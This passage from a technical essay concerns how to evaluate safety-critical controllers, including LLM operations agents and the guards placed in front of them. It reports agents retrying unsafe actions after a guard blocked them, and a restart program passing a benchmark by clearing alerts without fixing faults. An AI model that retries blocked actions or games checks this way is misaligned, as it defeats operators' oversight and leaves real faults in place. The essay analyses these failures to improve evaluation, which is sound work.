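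The benchmark checks whether a repair has removed the fault and made the service healthy again, rather than assuming so because the alerts have stopped. In an older benchmark, ITBench, a simple program that keeps restarting components, the software equivalent of the controller that repairs at every step, could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems by clearing the alert without fixing the fault.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, without noise | With noise | Successful repair, without noise | With noise |
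|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% |

Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis but clearly reduced successful repairs for only one of the four. Clark and colleagues found that agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, even when it was harmless. In one problem, the real fault was a missing setting in the part of an online shop that serves web pages. Stratus attributed the problem to a low memory limit in a different component and raised the limit, which did not fix the fault.

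Agents can often correct such mistakes because they notice that the failure persists and try something else. The repair score then records a success but, like state occupancy, does not count the needless change.

Because every SREGym problem contains a real fault, an agent is always right to suspect that something needs fixing. A fault-free problem, with only noise and perhaps a false alert, would test whether an agent can leave a healthy system alone. Any repair would be a false intervention. Such problems would also reveal the weakness of the restart program that did so well on ITBench.

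### Guards that block harmless actions

Operators can put a guard between an agent and the live system to stop dangerous actions. The guard is also a controller, and it intervenes by blocking actions. When it blocks a safe action, the system stays unharmed but useful work doesn't get done.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when data changes between an agent's decision and its action. Suppose an agent has read that a data snapshot passed its checks and is about to publish it. A guard should block the agent if the snapshot then fails a new check, but publishing is still safe if someone only adds an audit note to the record.

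One experiment tested several guards on 16 database operations, with 1,600 harmless changes for each guard. A "global" guard blocks the action if anything in the database has changed. A "version" guard blocks it if the relevant record has changed. A "condition" guard checks whether the facts that make the action safe still hold.

| Guard | Unsafe actions allowed | Harmless cases blocked | Operations safely completed |
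|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The last column includes operations that another program completed. The rate of blocked harmless actions completely separates the three guards, although an evaluator who counted only unsafe actions would rate them all as perfect.

The condition guard's advantage depends on a complete list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards missing from its list, and it let all five through. The version and global guards stopped three of them. A guard that blocks too much can therefore offer some protection against hazards its designer forgot.

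A guard blocks more attempts needlessly when harmless changes are more common. With 16 programs writing to the database at once, the version guard needlessly blocked 4.8% of all attempts when one change in ten was harmless, and 45.5% when seven in ten were. An operator who tested it only at the lower rate would badly underestimate how often it blocks attempts needlessly at the higher one.

Guards that watch for attacks also produce false blocks. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which formal monitors caught most attacks but raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs.

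### Damage that lasts and repairs that lead to more repairs

When a needless repair causes faults, as in the earlier two-state variant, the fall in occupancy depends on how long the damage lasts. A shock that weakens the heart for a few hours barely affects a yearly average, whereas a death counts as time outside the nominal state for the rest of the follow-up.

The gap in time alive depends heavily on how long patients are observed. Over the 1.4 years of MADIT-RIT, the estimated gap between conventional and high-rate programming was about two percentage points. If the same death rates continued for ten years, patients would be alive for about 79% of that period under conventional programming and 89% under high-rate programming. An evaluator who measures only time in a healthy state can therefore underestimate permanent damage in a short trial.

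Najafi and Mirzaei's model treats each needless repair as a separate event, but in practice one intervention can prompt another. Fleeman and Aleong report that in one study, 51% of patients who received inappropriate shocks went on to have coronary angiography, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Software agents can react in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues tested agents that had an outdated copy of the data and attempted an unsafe action, which a guard rightly blocked. When the guard reported only that the record had changed, the agents tried the unsafe action again 48.2% of the time. This fell to 1.6% when the guard's message gave the failed condition and the current value. The tests used only small models that ran locally, so stronger models may need less explanation.

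## Choosing measures for a safety-critical controller

The right measure depends on the question. To judge whether the system is safe, the first measures to check are how much time it spends in each dangerous state and how often it enters one. Average reward, compared with the reward for doing nothing, shows whether the controller is worth using. When a controller does badly, counts of false and missed interventions show what it is getting wrong. Detection delay shows how fast it responds, but is of little use without the rate of false interventions.

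| Measure | Question | Data needed | Blind spot | Controller that games it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State occupancy | Is the system safe? | True state | Needless repairs, brief disasters | Repairs all the time |
| Average reward | Is the controller worth its cost? | True state, actions, agreed rewards | Costs missing from the reward table | Waits out attacks because failures cost nothing in the table |
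| Action-mismatch rate, split into false and missed interventions | Why does it fail? | True state, actions, reference policy | How much each error matters | Does nothing while faults are rare |
| Detection delay | How fast does it respond? | Start of each fault, actions | False interventions, time to finish a repair | Cycles through every repair |
| Worst-case or tail loss | How bad can it get? | Very many runs, or a model of rare events | Everyday costs | Shuts the system down at the first doubt |

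Each controller in the last column does well on one measure and badly on at least one other, so an evaluator who uses several measures is much less likely to mistake a bad controller for a good one.

### One reward, or a limit on danger

Some engineers combine every cost into a single reward and rank controllers by it, mainly because the reward then counts the cost of every repair. In Kreidl's model of a computer under attack, average cost puts all 27 possible fixed policies on one scale. With a reset cost of 5, resetting a healthy system at every stage costs 5 per stage, eleven times as much as resetting only when an attack begins. Mean time between failures could not distinguish these two policies, because neither ever lets the system fail.

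Supporters of a single reward can also point out that any limit on danger implies a price for reducing it, even if nobody calculates that price. An operator who never calculates it may spend a great deal to prevent a minor fault in one machine and almost nothing to prevent a serious fault in another.

The alternative is to limit the time in dangerous states and minimise the cost of intervention within that limit. Mathematicians call this a constrained Markov decision process, and Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook of that name is the standard treatment. Hammar and Stadler use one to decide how many computers should run their online service, minimising the average number while keeping availability above a set level.

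The best argument for limits is that people can often agree on a limit when they can't agree on how large a penalty a failure should carry. A regulator can require that a cooling system be out of service for no more than an hour a year without choosing a penalty for a meltdown. A limit also rules out trade-offs that most people would reject but that a badly designed reward can allow by accident, as happened with the driving rewards that scored a crash above staying parked.

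### The limit as a linear program

Kreidl's model is small enough to illustrate the constrained approach. In the earlier example, an attack begins with probability 0.1 in each normal stage. If the controller waits, the attack causes a failure with probability 0.2 per stage. If it defends, the attack ends with probability 0.5 and causes a failure with probability 0.1. Defending costs 4, a reset costs 5, and resets always work.

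Suppose the operator wants the system to spend at most a fraction m of its time in the failed state. The controller waits when the system is normal (N) and resets it after a failure (F), so the only open decision is what to do under attack (A). That leaves five unknown state-action occupancies. The program is to minimise

4 d(A, defend) + 5 d(A, reset) + 5 d(F, reset)

subject to these conditions:

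- 0.1 d(N, wait) = 0.5 d(A, defend) + d(A, reset) + d(F, reset)
- d(F, reset) = 0.2 d(A, wait) + 0.1 d(A, defend)
- the five occupancies add up to 1, and none is negative
- d(F, reset) ≤ m.

The first two conditions require the system to leave the normal and failed states as often as it enters them. The last is the safety limit. Solving the program for several limits gives the following policies.

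| Limit on time in failure | Response at each stage of an attack | Time in normal operation | Average cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% or more | Wait | 62.5% | 0.31 |
| 3% | Reset with probability 24%, otherwise wait | 77.3% | 0.39 |
| 1% | Reset with probability 60%, otherwise wait | 86.4% | 0.43 |
| 0% | Reset | 90.9% | 0.45 |

The solution never includes defending, which costs more than resetting at once and still allows some failures.

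Between the extremes, the best policy is partly random, as is typical of constrained problems. Hammar and Stadler prove that the best strategy for their problem is a random mix of two threshold rules. An operator who doesn't want to act at random during an attack can reset every time instead, which here raises the cost only from 0.43 to 0.45.

Allowing one more percentage point of time in failure improves the average reward by about 0.023 per stage, so any limit between 0% and 6.25% implies a loss of about 2.27 per stage of failure, the break-even value found earlier. A designer who uses a single reward and sets that loss at 2.2 gets a controller that always waits, and the system is in failure 6.25% of the time. At 2.3, the controller always resets and the system never fails. If the designer instead sets a limit on time in failure, a small change in that limit causes only a small change in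 behaviour.

With a limit, however, the program uses up the whole allowance. If the limit is 1%, it accepts a failure every 100 stages to save 0.023 per stage, even if each failure really costs thousands. A designer can prevent this by keeping the limit and adding a rough cost of failure to the objective. Any failure cost above 2.27 then makes the program reset at once.

The program also assumes that the controller knows the true state. Hammar and Stadler solve their program within two minutes for systems of up to 2,048 computers, but they use the expected number of healthy computers as the state. Using uncertain alerts to decide when to recover a single computer is a much harder problem in general.

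### Rare disasters

Occupancy and average reward can both hide a rare disaster. At 50 steps per second, the digital twin of Najafi and Mirzaei would take about 1.6 billion steps in a year. A disaster lasting one second would take up about 0.000003% of the year. To lower the year's average reward by even 0.01, its total penalty would have to be about 16 million times the reward for a healthy step.

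A designer could put such a number in the reward table, but the score would then depend mostly on a guess. An infinite penalty doesn't solve the problem either because, as Kreidl points out, any policy with even the smallest chance of incurring it gets an infinitely bad score. In his model, one policy avoids that chance completely by resetting as soon as an attack begins. Few real controllers can reduce the chance of disaster to zero, and an infinite penalty would give all the rest the same score.

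Short tests can't rule out rare disasters. If none occurs in n independent runs, the true probability per run could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The main comparison in the digital-twin study ran each controller 1,000 times for 20 seconds, or about five and a half hours per controller. A controller with no disasters in that time could still have as many as one about every two hours.

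Tail measures are calculated from only the worst outcomes. The best known is conditional value at risk, the average loss over a chosen percentage of runs with the highest losses. Suppose one controller loses 10 points in every run, while another loses 5 points in 99.5% of runs and 1,000 in the rest. Their average losses are almost equal, at 10 and 9.98. Over the worst 1% of runs, the first loses 10 on average, but the second loses about 500.

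Tail measures need a lot of data. In a test of 300 runs, the number Najafi and Mirzaei used in several of their sensitivity tests, the second controller would have a 22% chance of producing no bad runs. Evaluators can get more information by starting runs close to the dangerous state, then weighting the results by how often the system gets there in normal operation. The digital-twin study reports averages and standard deviations, and its plot of returns covers the 5th to the 95th percentile, which leaves out the worst 5% of runs, where any disaster would be.

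A worst-case rule is stricter than a tail measure. Hammar and Stadler can require each computer to go through a recovery at fixed intervals, regardless of alerts, so that no intruder can avoid one for longer than the interval. Their published costs seem to leave out these forced recoveries. They report an average cost of 0.12 per step with a forced recovery every 5 steps and about 0.16 with none. But a recovery costs 1, so one every 5 steps costs 0.2 per step by itself. Adding the forced recoveries gives the following rough totals.

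| Forced recovery | Published cost per step | Cost including forced recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5 steps | 0.12 | about 0.32 |
| Every 15 steps | 0.17 | about 0.24 |
| Every 25 steps | 0.18 | about 0.22 |
| Never | about 0.16 | about 0.16 |

By these figures, the strictest guarantee roughly doubles the cost. An evaluator who considered only the worst case would go further and choose a controller that recovers every computer at every step.

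### Rules that test for both kinds of error

The US standard for automatic emergency braking tests for both failure to brake and needless braking. Under *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations, a car must brake in time to avoid a dummy car ahead and a dummy pedestrian. It must also pass two false-activation tests at 80 km/h, one driving towards a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks and the other driving between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart. In both, the system must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration to what the driver's braking produces.

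The standard includes collision tests, which a car fails if it never brakes by itself, and false-activation tests, which it fails if it brakes hard for everything. The standard checks for missed braking much more thoroughly than for needless braking. The collision tests cover a range of speeds and include pedestrians in the dark, while the false-activation tests use one speed and two scenes, both in daylight. No test takes the car under a bridge or an overhead sign, so a car that braked for every bridge could still pass. A car that needlessly braked at 0.2 g, losing about 7 km/h in one second, could also pass. The tests also don't estimate how often needless braking happens on the road.

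The standard is not yet binding on carmakers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued it in May 2024 with a deadline of September 2029 for most manufacturers. Litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration then left carmakers unsure whether it would take effect, as Harris, Cheatum and Brown explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026). On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*), but the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the proposal.

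The dispute involves both missed braking and false positives. In *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives* (2024), Boigon reported the industry's objection to the original rule. NHTSA's main reason for the delay is missed braking. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asks for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and a danger to road users.

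Industrial plants have safety systems that shut down a process when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Engineers rate such a system by its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't act when needed. Under the international standard IEC 61508, a rarely used system at safety integrity level 2 must have a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. This rating doesn't limit spurious trips, which are shutdowns of a healthy plant. Under IEC 61511, the related standard for process industries, designers therefore also specify a maximum spurious-trip rate.

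A pressure alarm shows why both figures matter. Suppose each sensor develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.02 per year, and engineers find them only at a yearly test. Each sensor also gives false alarms at a rate of 0.1 per year and takes a day to repair. If sensors fail independently, standard approximations give these results.

| Arrangement | Failure on demand | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | One every 10 years |
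| Two sensors, either can shut the plant down | 1 in 7,500 | One every 5 years |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1 in 50 | One every 18,000 years |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 1 in 2,500 | One every 6,000 years |

The last two spurious-trip figures are far too optimistic for a real plant, where a lightning strike or wiring fault can affect several sensors at once, but the comparison is still useful. An engineer who looked only at failure on demand would let either of two sensors shut the plant down, doubling the number of needless shutdowns. With three sensors, the plant avoids most of those shutdowns and still has a low probability of failure on demand.

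### What to report

Najafi and Mirzaei advise that any dashboard for a digital twin should show the mismatch rate, which measures how appropriate the controller's actions are, alongside the state of the system. This is good advice because, for their ranking heuristic, the two figures together are enough to show that needless repairs took up at least 45% of the time.

The pair still doesn't account for delay or for how serious each error is. On the corrected figures, doing nothing has a lower mismatch rate than the heuristic. In most cases, the pair also gives only a range for the numbers of false and missed interventions. A live dashboard has the further problem of showing the controller's labels instead of the true state.

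A fuller report on a safety-critical controller would contain the following.

1. Time in every state, with the number of visits to each dangerous state and the longest one. A single figure for "not nominal" would combine a noisy sensor with a plant about to fail.
2. Interventions by true state, as a table of state-action occupancies. Readers can work out false interventions, missed interventions and wrong repairs from this table, and apply their own costs.
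3. Delay for each type of fault, including the share of faults that the controller never repaired, with false interventions per healthy hour beside it.
4. Undiscounted reward per step over long runs, so that a healthy start doesn't dominate the score.
5. The same reward recalculated over the full range of any disputed penalty, with the points at which the ranking changes.
6. All of these figures for a controller that does nothing and one that always repairs.

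The digital-twin study includes a controller that does nothing, but it does not include one that always repairs. A controller that cycles through three repairs would have a very short detection delay. By the published transition and repair probabilities, it would also keep the system nominal about 99% of the time, compared with 94% for the belief-based planner. Yet its average reward would be about −0.26 per step, well below the 0.17 for doing nothing. Including this baseline would have shown designers not to choose a controller by its time in the nominal state or its detection delay.

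The same baseline shows why a useful sweep includes rewards that change the ranking of controllers. Let v be the reward for a healthy step during a needless repair, which the published table puts between −0.5 and −0.1, and suppose it is the same for every repair. The controller that cycles through repairs then earns about 0.99v per step, so it beats doing nothing once v exceeds about 0.17. Constant repair is therefore preferable to no repair if a twin under needless repair keeps half its value, but not if it keeps only a tenth. Najafi and Mirzaei halved and doubled the penalties, which kept v between −1.0 and −0.05, so this reversal could not appear in their results.

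Comparisons with a baseline should also cover individual runs. Najafi and Mirzaei did this with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a run under one controller scores higher than a run under another, minus the probability that it scores lower. Delta was only about 0.05 between the ranking heuristic and no intervention, so the heuristic scores higher in about 52% or 53% of pairs if ties are rare. The difference was still statistically significant (p < 0.001) because the test used 2,000 runs per controller.

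That small delta is hard to reconcile with the published averages and standard deviations, which would give a delta of about 0.54 if returns were normally distributed. It would make more sense if returns varied more than those standard deviations suggest, as the fault rates also imply.

### Estimating the measures in operation

The evaluator can look up the true state in a simulation but has to determine it some other way on a real machine. Each way of determining it suits different measures.

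Injected faults are best for measuring delay and missed repairs, because the engineer knows exactly when each fault began. They can't show how much time the system normally spends in each state, since the engineer decides how often faults occur, so estimating that requires combining the results with natural fault rates from maintenance records. Injected faults may also be easier to recognise than real ones. Najafi and Mirzaei measured the accuracy of their labels on injected faults, so the labels might have different errors for a real sensor that became noisy in some other way.

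Engineers can estimate how often a controller intervenes needlessly or misses a fault under normal conditions by auditing the system at random moments, including when the controller is doing nothing. Auditing only the repairs would reveal needless ones but not missed faults.

Suppose a controller makes repairs in 1,000 of 100,000 steps. Engineers audit 200 of the repairs and find that 120 were needless. They also audit 500 of the 99,000 steps without repairs and find a fault in two. The best estimates are 600 needless repairs and about 400 missed ones. The estimate of needless repairs has a margin of about 70, but the number of missed repairs could be anywhere from about 50 to 1,400. Most of the auditing effort should therefore go to steps without repairs.

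An evaluator can also label the states later, with information the controller didn't have, but those labels may still be wrong. The labelling algorithm in the digital-twin study used the whole run and recognised a noisy sensor only 21% of the time, so an evaluator using its labels would count most missed repairs for that fault as correct inaction.

If the evaluator knows the error rates of the labels, a simple formula corrects the occupancy:

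true nominal share = (observed share − f) / (h − f),

where h is the probability that a healthy system gets a nominal label and f is the probability that a faulty one does. For the machines in the opening example, whose labels read GOOD at 58.3% of inspections, this gives (0.583 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25), or the correct 67%. The correction is less reliable when labels barely distinguish the states. For the noisy sensor, h is 0.995 and f is about 0.79, so dividing by the difference makes any sampling error about five times as large.

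The formula doesn't correct the mismatch rate of a controller that acts on the same labels. To correct it, the evaluator needs separate evidence, such as a sensor the controller doesn't use.

Repairs can also destroy the evidence of whether they were needed. Once a controller has restarted a server, nobody can inspect the server's earlier state. The operator can save the logs and memory before each restart, or keep each part that a mechanic removes, so that someone can judge the repair later. Where a short delay is harmless, the operator can also postpone a random sample of repairs and see whether the fault was real or cleared by itself.

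When none of this is practical, an operator with many similar machines can assign controllers to them at random and compare breakdowns, losses and repair costs. The defibrillator trial compared its programming this way. Nobody has to know the true state at each moment, but the comparison shows only which controller did better, not why.
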